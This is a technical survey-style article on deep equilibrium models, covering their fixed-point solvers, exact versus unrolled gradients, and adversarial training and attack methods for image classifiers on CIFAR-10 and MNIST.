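# Adversarial training and trajectory regularization of deep equilibrium models

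## What a deep equilibrium model computes, and why it needs adversarial training

A deep equilibrium model (DEQ) is a neural network with a single learned layer. The network applies that layer repeatedly to its own output until the output stops changing, or uses a faster numerical method to find such a stable output. It then computes its answer from that stable output. An explicit network such as ResNet-18, a common image classifier, instead passes an image once through a fixed stack of different layers. DEQs are attractive mainly because they need little memory during training.

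Both kinds of network are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker has altered so slightly that a person would hardly notice, yet the network misclassifies them. The usual remedy is adversarial training, in which the network learns from such inputs. A DEQ also passes through a sequence of states before reaching its final one, and several researchers have tried to make this trajectory robust as well as its end point. Only a handful of papers, which appeared between 2021 and 2024, address the subject directly. Nearly all of them include experiments on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes.

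### The fixed point and the solver

Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*, introduced the design for language modelling. They started from networks that use the same weights in every layer, and noticed that the hidden states of such networks tend to converge as the depth grows: each further layer changes less. So they dropped the stack and solved directly for its limit, a state z* with

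z* = f(z*; x).

Here x is the input, z is the hidden state and f is the layer, which may contain a few sublayers. A state that f leaves unchanged for a given x is a fixed point of f. Every application of f uses the input x, which is called input injection. This is necessary because the state starts at z = 0 for every image, so the result could not otherwise depend on the image.

The simplest way to look for z* is plain iteration, which applies f repeatedly, using each output as the next state. In practice, DEQs mostly use Broyden's method or Anderson acceleration. Broyden's method searches for a root of f(z; x) − z, using the steps already taken to estimate how that difference responds to a change in z. Anderson acceleration combines several past states into the next guess. A layer with a one-number state illustrates the gain in speed. If f(z; x) = 0.9z + x, the fixed point is 10x. Plain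 iteration from zero needs 44 applications of f before one more would change the state by less than a thousandth of its size. Broyden's method, with full steps, reaches the fixed point at its second step, because the first step determines the slope exactly. Real layers are nonlinear and have thousands of dimensions, so solvers need more steps.

Relative error, ‖f(z; x) − z‖ / ‖f(z; x)‖, is the usual measure of how close a state z is to equilibrium. It is zero at a fixed point. A state with a relative error of 0.75 is far from equilibrium, because applying the layer once more would move it by three quarters of the new state's norm.

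A solver stops when the error falls below a tolerance or when it reaches a cap on the number of iterations. *Stabilizing Equilibrium Models by Jacobian Regularization* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2021) reports that the number of iterations a DEQ needs to reach the same tolerance grows during training, more than threefold in some models, and that practitioners cope by capping it. The cap limits the running time, but the solver may then return a state that isn't a fixed point. *Lipschitz Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Sato and Iiduka, 2026) gives an example from a DEQ image classifier on CIFAR-10. With a tolerance of 0.001 and a cap of 18 iterations, the ordinary model used an average of 18.0 iterations per test input, so it almost always stopped because it had reached the cap.

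Once the solver stops, a small final part of the network, called the classification head, turns the state into one score per class. Every intermediate state has the same shape as the last one, so the head can classify any of them. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models with Explicit Regulations*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2023) contrast DEQs with networks like ResNets, whose intermediate representations often have the wrong shape for the final layer. Both attackers and defenders have used the fact that a DEQ's intermediate states can be classified.

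The memory saving comes from the backward pass, which computes the gradients for training. An explicit network has to store the output of every layer for this pass. A DEQ stores only the final state, the input and the layer, however many iterations the solver took, because implicit differentiation gives the gradient at a fixed point from the equation z* = f(z*; x) alone. Bai and colleagues measured memory savings of up to 88% in their language models. The gradient formula assumes that the solver has reached a fixed point. The solver also needs memory, both during training and when the finished model is in use, because Broyden's method stores its past updates and Anderson acceleration stores its past states.

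### The multiscale version for images

Image classifiers usually shrink the picture in stages, which a single repeated layer cannot do. *Multiscale Deep Equilibrium Models* (Bai, Koltun and Kolter, 2020) introduced the multiscale DEQ, whose state instead holds several feature maps at once, one for each resolution. Each application of the layer passes every map through a small residual block (two convolutions with a shortcut around them), then mixes the maps by scaling them up or down and adding them together. The input enters only at the highest resolution. The other maps start with no information about the picture and receive it through the mixing. The solver finds an equilibrium for all the maps jointly.

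The multiscale DEQ keeps the same dropout mask for the whole fixed-point solve. Dropout randomly switches off parts of a network during training and normally draws a new mask at each use, but if the mask changed each time the layer was applied, there would be no stable fixed point to find. The model also replaces batch normalization, which made the fixed point much harder to reach, with group normalization.

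On clean CIFAR-10 images, a multiscale DEQ with about 10 million parameters, trained with data augmentation, reached 93.8% accuracy, against 92.9% for a ResNet-18 of the same size. With 170,000 parameters and no augmentation, the gap was wider, at 87.1% against 81.6%. Training used over 60% less GPU memory than ResNets and DenseNets did, but the model ran 2.7 times slower than ResNet-101, a much deeper explicit network. Because this type of DEQ is competitive on clean images, a fair comparison under attack should use explicit networks of the same size and account for the DEQ's considerable extra computing time.

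### Attacks, and training against them

For an image x with label y, a classifier h and a loss ℓ that is large when the prediction is bad, the attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

maximize ℓ(h(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm determines what counts as a small change. Most of the DEQ experiments use the ℓ∞ norm with ε = 8/255, so each colour value of each pixel may move by at most 8 of its 255 steps. Others use the ℓ2 norm, the ordinary length of the whole change. Limits in the two norms are hard to compare. If all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image move by 8/255, the ℓ2 length of the change is about 1.74.

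Adversarial training puts this maximization inside the training objective. Gurumurthy, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Joint inference and input optimization in equilibrium networks*, write it for a DEQ with parameters θ as

minimize over θ the sum over i of max ℓ(h(xᵢ + δᵢ), yᵢ), with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for each image i.

Adversarial training is a min-max problem. The inner part finds the worst perturbation for the current network, and the outer part adjusts the network to withstand it. Nobody can solve the inner part exactly for a deep network, so the network's robustness depends on how well an attack approximates the solution.

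The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, moves the input a small step in a direction that increases the loss, and returns it to the allowed region if it has left. PGD-10 takes ten such steps. PGD-AT is adversarial training that replaces each batch of images with PGD examples generated against the current model. This takes a lot of computation for a DEQ, because each PGD step requires one solve to find the fixed point and normally a second to compute the gradient. A training step with PGD-10 therefore takes about eleven pairs of solves, compared with one pair in ordinary training.

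TRADES instead keeps the loss on the clean image and adds a penalty for the difference between the model's predictions on that image and on its attacked version. The penalty's weight controls the trade-off between clean accuracy and stability.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack. This number is an upper limit on the model's true robustness, because a stronger attack might have found perturbations that this one missed. For that reason, researchers like to report accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. Two are PGD variants that adapt their own step size (APGD). Another, Square, uses no gradients. It changes square patches of the image at random and keeps the changes that push the model toward a wrong classification.

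The set includes Square partly to help detect gradient obfuscation, in which a model looks robust only because the attacker's gradients are wrong or useless. Harmful inputs still exist, but PGD follows bad gradients and misses them, so the measured accuracy is high. High accuracy under PGD that collapses under Square is a warning sign, because Square has less information and should be the weaker attack. DEQs may be prone to this problem because their gradient is calculated separately at the final state, ignoring the path the solver took, and is wrong if the solver has not converged.

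### Why an attractor gives no protection

*A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Deep Equilibrium Models* (Yang, Pang and Liu, 2022) notes that experiments contradict the expectation that DEQs are robust without adversarial training. The argument for expecting robustness is that if z* is an attractor, a state to which nearby states return under iteration, then a small disturbance should die out. The reason this argument fails depends on what the attacker can change.

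The layer f(z; x) = 0.9z + x has a fixed point at z = 10x. If the state is pushed away from this point while x is held fixed, each application of the layer shrinks the displacement by a tenth, and less than a tenth of it remains after 22 applications. This makes the layer stable against changes to the state, but an attacker on a DEQ image classifier can't access the state, which always starts at zero, and changes x instead. Input injection feeds the changed x into every application, so the iteration converges just as reliably to a different fixed point.

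Yang, Li and colleagues compared the relative error at the final state for clean and attacked inputs in an adversarially trained DEQ, and found similar distributions. The attacked inputs converged about as well as the clean ones, but to different states.

How far the fixed point can move depends on two properties of the layer. Let L_z be its Lipschitz constant in the state, the largest factor by which f can stretch the distance between two states when the input stays the same. Let L_x be the corresponding constant in the input. Write z*(x) for the fixed point of the clean image and z*(x + δ) for that of the attacked one. Both satisfy their own fixed-point equation, so their difference equals f(z*(x + δ); x + δ) − f(z*(x); x). Adding and subtracting f(z*(x + δ); x) separates the effect of the input from the effect of the state:

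‖z*(x + δ) − z*(x)‖ ≤ L_x ‖δ‖ + L_z ‖z*(x + δ) − z*(x)‖.

If L_z is below 1, the last term can move to the left-hand side, and division gives

‖z*(x + δ) − z*(x)‖ ≤ L_x / (1 − L_z) · ‖δ‖.

Applying the same split at each iteration shows where the denominator comes from. Each iteration adds a new error of at most L_x ‖δ‖ from the perturbed input and carries over at most L_z times the previous error. If the clean and perturbed iterations both start at zero, the total error is at most L_x ‖δ‖ (1 + L_z + L_z² + …), a geometric series that sums to L_x ‖δ‖ / (1 − L_z).

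The bound is tight for the linear layer f(z; x) = az + bx with a = 0.9 and b = 1. Its fixed point is z* = bx/(1 − a) = 10x, so an input change of 8/255, about 0.031, moves z* by about 0.31. The layer is a contraction, meaning L_z is below 1, and iterating it from any starting state converges to the fixed point, but it still magnifies the input change tenfold. With a = 0.99, the factor would be 100.

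Most of that magnification builds up over repeated applications. With a = 0.9, a change in the input moves the state by the same amount after one application, by 5.7 times as much after 8, and by 8.5 times as much after 18. Earlier states are less sensitive in this example, but they are also further from the fixed point.

An attacker benefits when the network magnifies some input features more than others. If it magnified every feature tenfold, the shift in the state and the distance to the decision boundary would both grow tenfold, and the attacker would gain nothing. Suppose instead that the state has two coordinates, one settling at 10p and the other at q, where p and q are two features of the input, and the head chooses the class by the sign of their sum. For an image with p = 0 and q = 0.3, the sum is 0.3. Decreasing q by 8/255 lowers the sum only to about 0.27, but decreasing p by the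 same amount lowers it to about -0.01 and reverses the decision. A real network has thousands of directions in which this can happen, and PGD is good at finding the ones that flip the prediction.

Jafarpour, Davydov and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Implicit Networks via Non-Euclidean Contractions*, prove a sharper version of the bound. They replace L_z in the denominator with a one-sided Lipschitz constant, which is never larger than L_z and can be negative. For the linear layer, this constant is a, including its sign. When a = −0.9, the fixed point is x/1.9, so it moves by about half the input change. The one-sided bound gives the exact factor, 1/1.9, while the ordinary bound gives 10. Jafarpour and colleagues also argue for measuring in the ℓ∞ norm, because a network with a small ℓ2 constant can still be very sensitive to tiny changes spread over all the pixels, like those the 8/255 attack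 makes.

Neither bound is very informative about the DEQs in common use, though. As Sato and Iiduka explain, an ordinary multiscale DEQ combines convolutions, normalization and activations in a way that does not guarantee a contraction, and the ordinary bound no longer applies once L_z reaches 1. The fixed point may not even be an attractor. Bai and colleagues (2021) illustrate this with a curve whose slope is above 1 at the fixed point. A solver can find the fixed point, but plain iteration may move away from it or oscillate. The linear layer with a = 1.1 behaves this way. Its fixed point is −10x, which Broyden's method reaches in two steps, while plain iteration diverges. The attractor argument therefore rests on a premise that may not hold for general DEQs, and its conclusion does not follow even when the premise holds.

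A contractive layer can still amplify input changes by far more than a factor of ten. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Expressive Power of Implicit Models*, study the layer f(z; x) = z − η(xz − 1), with η and x between 0 and 1. For each x the layer is a contraction in z, but its fixed point is 1/x, which becomes arbitrarily steep near zero. A small change in x moves the fixed point by about the same amount at x = 1 and by about a hundred times as much at x = 0.1. They prove more generally that layers that contract in z for each input, with a factor that may come close to 1 for some inputs, can represent any locally Lipschitz function, meaning any function with a finite steepness around each input but possibly no overall limit.

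They consider this a strength because the sensitivity belongs to the function the network is supposed to learn, and they advise against forcing one global limit on it because that would reduce expressive power. The argument is convincing for their own case studies, such as image reconstruction, where the right answer can change quickly with the input. It applies less well to robust classification, where the working assumption is that the correct label stays the same everywhere within 8/255 of the image. The target function is then flat in that region, so any steepness there comes from the network, and ordinary training on clean images does little to discourage it.

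Results from 2021 already showed that ordinary training can leave DEQs vulnerable to adversarial attacks. Gurumurthy and colleagues trained small multiscale DEQs on clean images only, then attacked them using PGD with an ℓ2 limit of 1. Accuracy fell from 99.45% to 80.1% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 78.47% to 2.38% on CIFAR-10. These classifiers were weak to begin with, so a better model might still have been more robust.

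Yang, Pang and Liu trained DEQ-Large, a model with about as many parameters as ResNet-18, on clean CIFAR-10 images, following the 2021 recipe of Bai and colleagues. They attacked it with ordinary PGD-10 and used the head to classify each of the eight states along the way. The first state classified 38.81% of the clean images correctly and 2.00% of the attacked ones. By the second state, clean accuracy had risen to 82.62% and robust accuracy had already fallen to zero, so the attack did not depend on a long build-up over many iterations. The final state classified 92.53% of the clean test images correctly and 0% under PGD-10. Gradient obfuscation can make a model look more robust than it is, but it does not undermine this result, because a successful attack shows that the harmful inputs exist.

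## Choosing the gradient: exact, unrolled, or solved together with the attack

Adversarial training uses two gradients of the loss. PGD uses the gradient with respect to the image x to change the pixels, and the optimizer then uses the gradient with respect to the weights θ to update the layer. In an explicit network, backpropagation computes both correctly, apart from rounding. In a DEQ, they can be computed in several ways, which differ in the computing resources they use and the errors they introduce.

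An error in the weight gradient tends to show up as poor accuracy, but an error in the input gradient is easier to miss because it can cause gradient obfuscation in both training and testing. In each model they trained adversarially, Yang, Pang and Liu used the same type of gradient for the training attacks and the weight updates, so their choice of gradient affected both the strength of the attacks and the quality of the updates.

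### Implicit differentiation

Write J, f_x and f_θ for the derivatives of the layer f with respect to the state, the input and the weights, all taken at the fixed point. If x changes by a small amount dx, the fixed point moves by some amount dz*. Both sides of z* = f(z*; x) must change equally, so

dz* = J dz* + f_x dx, which gives dz* = (I − J)⁻¹ f_x dx.

Let g be the gradient of the loss L with respect to the final state. The loss changes by gᵀdz*, and rearranging gives

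∂L/∂x = f_xᵀ u*, where u* = (I − Jᵀ)⁻¹ g.

The same steps for the weights give ∂L/∂θ = f_θᵀ u*. These two formulas are the exact gradient. The vector u*, known as the adjoint, has one entry for each entry of the state. Each entry is how much the loss would rise, per unit of disturbance, if a small disturbance were added to that part of the layer's output and the state then settled at its new equilibrium. Both gradients contain the same u* because changing a pixel and changing a weight both disturb the layer's output.

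Inverting I − J directly is out of the question. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *On Training Implicit Models*, note that J can have more than a million rows and columns. But u* also satisfies

u* = Jᵀu* + g,

which is another fixed-point equation, this time a linear one. A solver can start from u = 0 and search for u* just as it searched for z*. Each iteration needs only the product Jᵀu, which automatic differentiation computes with one backward pass through the layer, without ever building J. This is the second solve that a DEQ normally performs for every gradient. It is expensive: Geng and colleagues cite more than 30 Broyden iterations per backward pass, and training times of weeks on eight GPUs for a small implicit model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, where explicit models usually take days.

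In the linear layer f(z; x) = az + bx, J is the number a. The adjoint equation becomes u = au + g, so u* = g/(1 − a), and the gradient of the state with respect to the input is b/(1 − a), the slope of the fixed point as a function of x. Near a = 1, small errors in a change this gradient a lot. Gradients in a real layer are similarly sensitive when I − J is close to singular, and Geng and colleagues suggest that this may make training unstable.

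If the first solver stops early, the second solve still returns a vector, but that vector is not the gradient of anything the network computed. At a true fixed point, the implicit gradient is very accurate. Geng and colleagues tested it on a small random layer with a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, iterating until the relative error fell below 0.00001. Its cosine similarity with the gradient from backpropagating through all the iterations was always above 0.9999, where 1 means the same direction.

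### The unrolled gradient

Geng and colleagues proposed a cheaper substitute, which they named the phantom gradient. It starts from the solver's last state, treats that state as a constant, and applies the layer k more times with damping:

ẑ₀ = the solver's last state,

ẑₜ = (1 − λ) ẑₜ₋₁ + λ f(ẑₜ₋₁; x), for t = 1, …, k.

Ordinary backpropagation through these k steps gives the gradients for x and θ. The damping factor λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far each step moves toward the layer's output. It doesn't change the fixed points, because the layer's output already equals the state there. Yang, Pang and Liu used k = 5 and λ = 0.5 in their main experiments.

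If the layer is a contraction, a larger k brings the result closer to the exact gradient but takes more time and memory. A smaller λ slows this convergence but makes the calculation more numerically stable. The version that needs the least computation takes one undamped step, which replaces u* with g and ignores the feedback. *Visual Implicit Autoregressive Modeling* (2026) describes this one-step gradient as a practical way to train large implicit models with constant memory.

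The unrolled gradient omits x's effect on the solver's last state, but it is the correct gradient of the k steps it covers, whether or not the solver converged. Geng and colleagues point out that implicit differentiation lacks this property.

### The two gradients on a linear layer

For f(z; x) = az + bx, write Dₜ for the derivative of ẑₜ with respect to x. It starts at D₀ = 0, because the starting state counts as a constant, and each step gives

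Dₜ = (1 − λ + λa) Dₜ₋₁ + λb.

Summing the geometric series after k steps gives

Dₖ = b/(1 − a) · [1 − (1 − λ + λa)ᵏ].

The unrolled gradient is therefore the exact gradient multiplied by the factor in square brackets. The values for k = 5 and λ = 0.5 are as follows.

| a | Exact gradient | Unrolled gradient | Unrolled as a share of exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2b | 1.53b | 76% |
| 0.9 | 10b | 2.26b | 23% |
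| 0.99 | 100b | 2.48b | 2.5% |
| 1.1 | −10b | 2.76b | −28% |

In one dimension, with a between 0 and 1, the shortfall does not weaken an ℓ∞ attack. PGD in that norm usually uses only the sign of the gradient, moving each pixel by a fixed amount in that direction.

With more dimensions, the shortfall can change the gradient's sign. In the earlier example with two image features p and q, the class depends on the sign of 10p + q. Suppose the first term comes from a coordinate with a = 0.9 and the second from one with a = 0, and brightening some pixel by one unit raises p by 1 and lowers q by 5. The true effect on the sum is 10 − 5 = 5. The unrolled gradient keeps 23% of the first term and 97% of the second, which gives about −2.6, so the attack would move this pixel the wrong way. The unrolled gradient mostly underestimates the directions in which feedback builds up slowly, which are also where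 a contractive DEQ can magnify an input change the most.

In the last row of the table, the exact gradient has the wrong sign. At a = 1.1, where plain iteration diverges, eight steps from zero give a state of bx(1.1⁸ − 1)/0.1, or about 11.4bx, so the true derivative is about +11.4b. The exact formula gives −10b, the slope of a fixed point that the iteration never approached. Every signed attack step therefore goes the wrong way and makes the image easier to classify. The unrolled gradient is too small, at 2.76b, but has the right sign.

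Broyden's method, by contrast, finds the fixed point at −10bx, so the exact gradient, −10b, is correct and the unrolled gradient has the wrong sign. Once a layer stops being a contraction, which gradient is correct depends on what the solver computed. This matters in practice because adversarial training with the exact gradient and few solver iterations can produce a DEQ whose solver no longer converges.

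Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2026), in *Gradient descent dynamics for deep equilibrium models*, prove that the same factor relates the two weight gradients in a linear DEQ with a scalar state, assuming the forward solve is exact. If the factor is positive, gradient descent on the weights follows the same path as with the exact gradient, but at a different speed. If it is zero, training stops, and if it is negative, training increases the loss.

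Their example of a stall uses two steps with no damping, where the factor is 1 − a². The target function is f(x) = x, and training starts at a = 0 and b = √8. The weights drift toward a = −1 and b = √5, where the factor is zero, and the average squared error gets stuck near 0.014. The forward solve is exact throughout, so the stall comes from the approximate gradient. Training from the same start succeeds with a single step, or with any number of steps if λ is below 2/3. This is a narrow argument for the damping in the usual recipe, since a practical DEQ has thousands of dimensions and an imperfect solver.

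Geng and colleagues prove a more general condition under which an approximate gradient still points uphill, meaning that its inner product with the exact gradient is positive. For the unrolled gradient at a true fixed point, it comes to

‖[(1 − λ)I + λJ]ᵏ‖ < 1/κ²,

where κ is the ratio between the largest and smallest singular values of f_θ, a measure of how unevenly the weights affect the layer. For a one-number state κ is 1, and with λ = 0.5 the condition holds for any a between −3 and 1. For larger states it is very demanding. If J has an eigenvalue of 0.9, then with k = 5 the left side is at least 0.77 and κ would have to be below 1.14. Real layers are unlikely to be that even. A large enough k always satisfies the condition when the layer is a contraction, but nobody has shown that k = 5 is large enough, so the case for the unrolled gradient rests on experiments.

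### How the two gradients perform in experiments

On clean images, the unrolled gradient does at least as well as the exact one. Geng and colleagues trained a multiscale DEQ with 170,000 parameters on CIFAR-10, without dropout. It reached 83.7% accuracy with the exact gradient and 85.8% with the unrolled one (k = 5, λ = 0.5). With 10 million parameters, the unrolled gradient raised accuracy from 93.8% to 95.0%, and training was 1.4 times as fast. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy from 75.3% to 75.7%, and training was 1.7 times as fast. In language modelling, however, it made one standard DEQ clearly worse, raising its perplexity, an error measure, from 24.0 to 25.7.

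The unrolled gradient trains a better classifier than the exact formula, even though it is an approximation. Geng and colleagues observed that the largest eigenvalue of J stayed around 1 in magnitude in models trained with the unrolled gradient, which they interpret as a hidden form of Jacobian regularization. Early in training, when the solver converges poorly, the k extra steps also act like a small ordinary network that refines the rough state, and backpropagation through them is correct.

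Dandapanthula and Ramdas found further signs that a gradient can be more useful without being more accurate. They trained a small multiscale DEQ on CIFAR-10 with five different approximate gradients and a cap of 22 Broyden iterations. The unrolled gradient with k = 5 and λ = 0.5 gave the best test accuracy, 85.3% against 81.6% for the one-step gradient, even though the solver's final relative error was larger, at 0.12 against 0.016. In a separate test with accurately solved fixed points, they compared single weight updates based on two and three terms of the series for (I − J)⁻¹. The three-term gradient differed from the exact gradient by 91% to 149% of its length, compared with 74% to 95% for the two-term gradient, yet it reduced the loss by 17% to 25% more. They trained only once with each method and never with the exact gradient, and both tests concern weight updates on clean images.

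Yang, Pang and Liu compared the two gradients directly in attacks on a DEQ-Large model that they had trained by PGD-AT with the unrolled gradient. Under PGD-10 at 8/255, the model's final state classified 48.03% of the test images correctly when the attack used the exact gradient, and 42.67% when it used the unrolled one. The unrolled attack was stronger even though the model had trained against attacks of that type. Testing with only the exact-gradient attack would have overstated the model's robustness.

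When Yang, Pang and Liu raised the number of backward iterations from 7 to as many as 20, measured robustness fell by only about one point, so an imprecise backward solve doesn't explain the gap. A more likely reason is that the model's forward pass itself ends with the unrolled steps. The unrolled gradient is therefore the true derivative of the last part of the computation, while the exact gradient describes a fixed point that the solver only came close to. Even the unrolled attack leaves out the earlier part of the solver's path, so Yang, Pang and Liu went on to build attacks from gradients at intermediate states.

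The unrolled gradient sped up adversarial training less than ordinary training. With the same solver settings, adversarial training processed 35.4 images per second with the unrolled gradient, 25% more than the 28.3 with the exact one. The unrolled gradient removes most of the time spent on the second solve, but PGD still has to find a new fixed point after every step.

### Solving for the state, the adjoint and the attack at once

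Gurumurthy and colleagues attacked that remaining cost. PGD solves for z* and u* to high precision, takes one small step in the input, and then solves for both again. Much of the precision is wasted, because the input is about to change anyway. Their method, joint inference and input optimization (JIIO), doesn't wait for either solve to finish. For an attack, each iteration makes three updates at once:

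z ← f(z; x + δ)

u ← Jᵀu + g

δ ← Π(δ + α f_xᵀ u).

J, g and f_x are the derivatives at the current state and input, α is the attack's step size, and Π returns δ to the allowed region. The first line is one step toward the fixed point, the second is one step toward the adjoint, and the third is one PGD step using the current estimate of the adjoint. If all three stop changing, then z is the fixed point for the attacked image, u is its adjoint, and no small permitted change in δ would raise the loss to first order. The three updates in effect define one larger DEQ whose fixed point includes the attack.

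The method has a second interpretation as constrained optimization. The attacker wants to maximize ℓ(z, y) over z and δ, subject to the constraint z = f(z; x + δ). The standard approach attaches a multiplier u to the constraint and forms the Lagrangian

ℓ(z, y) + uᵀ(f(z; x + δ) − z).

Setting the Lagrangian's derivative with respect to u to zero gives the fixed-point equation. Doing the same for z gives the adjoint equation, g + Jᵀu − u = 0. For δ, the condition is f_xᵀu = 0 if δ is inside the allowed region, and on the boundary f_xᵀu must point straight outward. So the adjoint is the multiplier, and JIIO is a variant of the primal-dual gradient method, which updates the variables and multipliers together instead of enforcing the constraint at every step.

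The constraint therefore does not hold during the run. An iterate may have a high loss only because its state isn't the one the network would reach for that image, so Gurumurthy and colleagues chose the output with a rule of thumb that weighed the loss against how nearly the equations held.

The converged adjoint also saves work in the weight update. When the attack is at an optimum, the weight gradient is just f_θᵀu*, with the u* that the attack has already found. Changing θ also changes the best δ, but this has no first-order effect on the loss, because small permitted changes in δ no longer alter the loss at an optimum. Training therefore does not have to backpropagate through the attack or solve for the fixed point and adjoint again. PGD-AT also treats the finished perturbation as a constant, but it still has to solve for both at the attacked image. The shortcut works because the attacker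 and the defender share one loss with opposite signs. With different losses, the method would need a second round of backpropagation through the joint system.

### What joint training achieved

Gurumurthy and colleagues trained small multiscale DEQs, with two resolutions of 24 channels each, on CIFAR-10 for 20 epochs and on MNIST for 10. They compared training on clean images, PGD examples and JIIO examples, and tested each model with both attacks. All limits are in the ℓ2 norm. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the spread over repeated runs.

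| Data and limit | Trained on | Clean test | PGD test | JIIO test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 1 | Clean | 99.45 ± 0.03 | 80.1 ± 1.87 | 65.88 ± 4.72 |
| MNIST, ε = 1 | PGD | 99.18 ± 0.03 | 96.53 ± 0.05 | 95.74 ± 0.04 |
| MNIST, ε = 1 | JIIO | 99.32 ± 0.09 | 95.74 ± 0.22 | 96.63 ± 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | Clean | 78.47 ± 0.94 | 2.38 ± 0.41 | 3.71 ± 4.01 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | PGD | 54.91 ± 1.01 | 37.4 ± 0.26 | 36.17 ± 0.55 |
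| CIFAR-10, ε = 1 | JIIO | 55.54 ± 0.82 | 37.31 ± 0.67 | 37.77 ± 0.84 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | Clean | 78.47 ± 0.94 | 4.54 ± 1.33 | 4.85 ± 2.93 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | PGD | 68.48 ± 0.81 | 51.77 ± 0.75 | 50.14 ± 0.74 |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 0.5 | JIIO | 67.79 ± 2.33 | 51.39 ± 0.56 | 51.25 ± 0.66 |

On CIFAR-10 with ε = 1, either form of adversarial training raised robust accuracy from a few per cent to about 37%, and lowered clean accuracy from about 78% to 55%. When each model is judged by the stronger of the two attacks, the JIIO-trained model's robust accuracy is about one point higher on CIFAR-10 at either limit, and the two are level on MNIST. These differences are too close to the spread between runs to show that either form is better.

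In the first MNIST row, the undefended model kept 80% accuracy under PGD but only 66% under JIIO, so PGD missed many harmful inputs even though this model had never been trained against it. Both attacks also depend on gradients at or near the final state, and the evaluation included no gradient-free attack, such as Square, to check their results. The true robustness on CIFAR-10 may therefore be well below 37%.

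The gain in speed is much clearer. Attacking a single MNIST image took 1,401 milliseconds with 80 JIIO iterations and 4,360 milliseconds with 20 PGD steps. Most of this difference comes from the solver iterations within each PGD step. Each step can take up to 18 forward and 20 backward iterations, so 20 steps can require 360 evaluations of the layer and 400 backward passes through it, while 80 JIIO iterations require about 80 of each. Over whole training runs, the speedup fell to a little over twofold. Training took 9 to 10 hours with JIIO instead of 20 to 21 on CIFAR-10, and 5 to 6 instead of 13 to 14 on MNIST. Memory use was almost the same, at 2.19 GB against 2.15 GB for a batch of 96 CIFAR-10 images.

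The joint system is harder to solve than an ordinary DEQ. Gurumurthy and colleagues report that it often needs 50 to 100 iterations, compared with 10 to 20. Yang, Pang and Liu attribute the difficulty to coupling between the three updates, in which an error in the state affects the adjoint, which affects the input, which affects the state again.

For example, suppose f(z; x) = 0.9z + x and we minimize z²/2 over x, so that x needs no bound. If both solves finish before each step in x, gradient descent converges for any step size below 0.02. If all three variables are updated together without damping or acceleration, it converges only for step sizes below about 0.0016, roughly twelve times smaller. With a larger step, x changes faster than z and u can adjust, and all three oscillate with growing amplitude.

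To counter this, Gurumurthy and colleagues damped all three updates and applied Anderson acceleration to the joint system. They avoided Broyden's method because it can converge to any point where the equations hold, which could be a poor stationary point instead of an optimum. Jacobian regularization normally penalizes the size of J at the fixed point, but they applied it at a randomly chosen iterate to keep the layer stable along the whole path as well as at its end. This is an early case of regularizing the trajectory of an adversarially trained DEQ. They didn't report what this change to the regularization contributed to robustness.

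Stopping the joint iteration early saves time but is risky in adversarial training. The same researchers trained image generators with 40 iterations and got good results, but they warn that cutting the iterations in adversarial training would significantly reduce robustness, though they give no figures. This difference is plausible because a generator's loss falls when the inner optimization succeeds, so training favours weights for which 40 iterations are enough. In adversarial training, the inner optimization is the attack, and the classifier's loss falls when it fails. Training can therefore favour weights on which a shortened attack fails, and the resulting network would resist the training attack but few others.

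These experiments also include no explicit network. Gurumurthy and colleagues compared two ways of training the same DEQ, so their results support JIIO as a faster replacement for PGD in this setting. They can't show whether a ResNet of the same size would have exceeded 37%, or reached it in a fraction of the nine hours. No one has published JIIO training for a model the size of DEQ-Large.

### Reversible solvers

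All the methods so far avoid backpropagating through the solver. The direct way to do this is to store every iteration and differentiate through all of them, but *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth* (2026) notes that the memory required grows in proportion to the number of iterations. *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (McCallum, Arora and Foster, 2025) shows how to get the same gradient in constant memory.

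Their solver keeps two copies of the state, y and z, both starting at zero, and updates them in turn:

y ← (1 − β) y + β f(z; x)

z ← (1 − β) z + β f(y; x).

The second line uses the new y. If the layer is a contraction and β is not too large, both copies converge to the usual fixed point. Unlike Broyden's method, this procedure can run backwards. Given the new y and z, the old z is the only unknown in the second line, so we can solve for it. The first line then gives the old y. During the backward pass, the model reconstructs one earlier step at a time and applies ordinary backpropagation to it, so only the last pair of states has to stay in memory.

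McCallum and colleagues call the result exact in a different sense from implicit differentiation. They treat the model as the finite sequence of steps that ran, and the gradient is the true derivative of that sequence whether or not it converged. For the linear layer with a = 1.1 and β = 0.5, four steps of the reversible solver produce a state of about 3.2bx, far from the fixed point at −10bx. The reversible gradient is about +3.2b, which is correct for the network's output, whereas implicit differentiation would again return −10b.

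The gradient is exact only up to rounding error. Reversing a step requires dividing by 1 − β, which magnifies small errors tenfold when β = 0.9. McCallum and colleagues used values from 0.5 to 0.9 and did the additions and subtractions in 64-bit precision. The solver also converges no faster than damped plain iteration.

On clean CIFAR-10 images, a reversible DEQ with 10 million parameters reached 94.4% accuracy with an average of 8 function evaluations, compared with 93.8% with 15 for the multiscale DEQ and 92.9% for ResNet-18. It is uncertain how much of this improvement comes from the gradient, because the reversible model also has a different architecture, with a separate fixed-point block for each image resolution and ordinary downsampling layers between them. Geng and colleagues also reported a higher accuracy, 95.0%, for a multiscale DEQ of the same size trained with the unrolled gradient.

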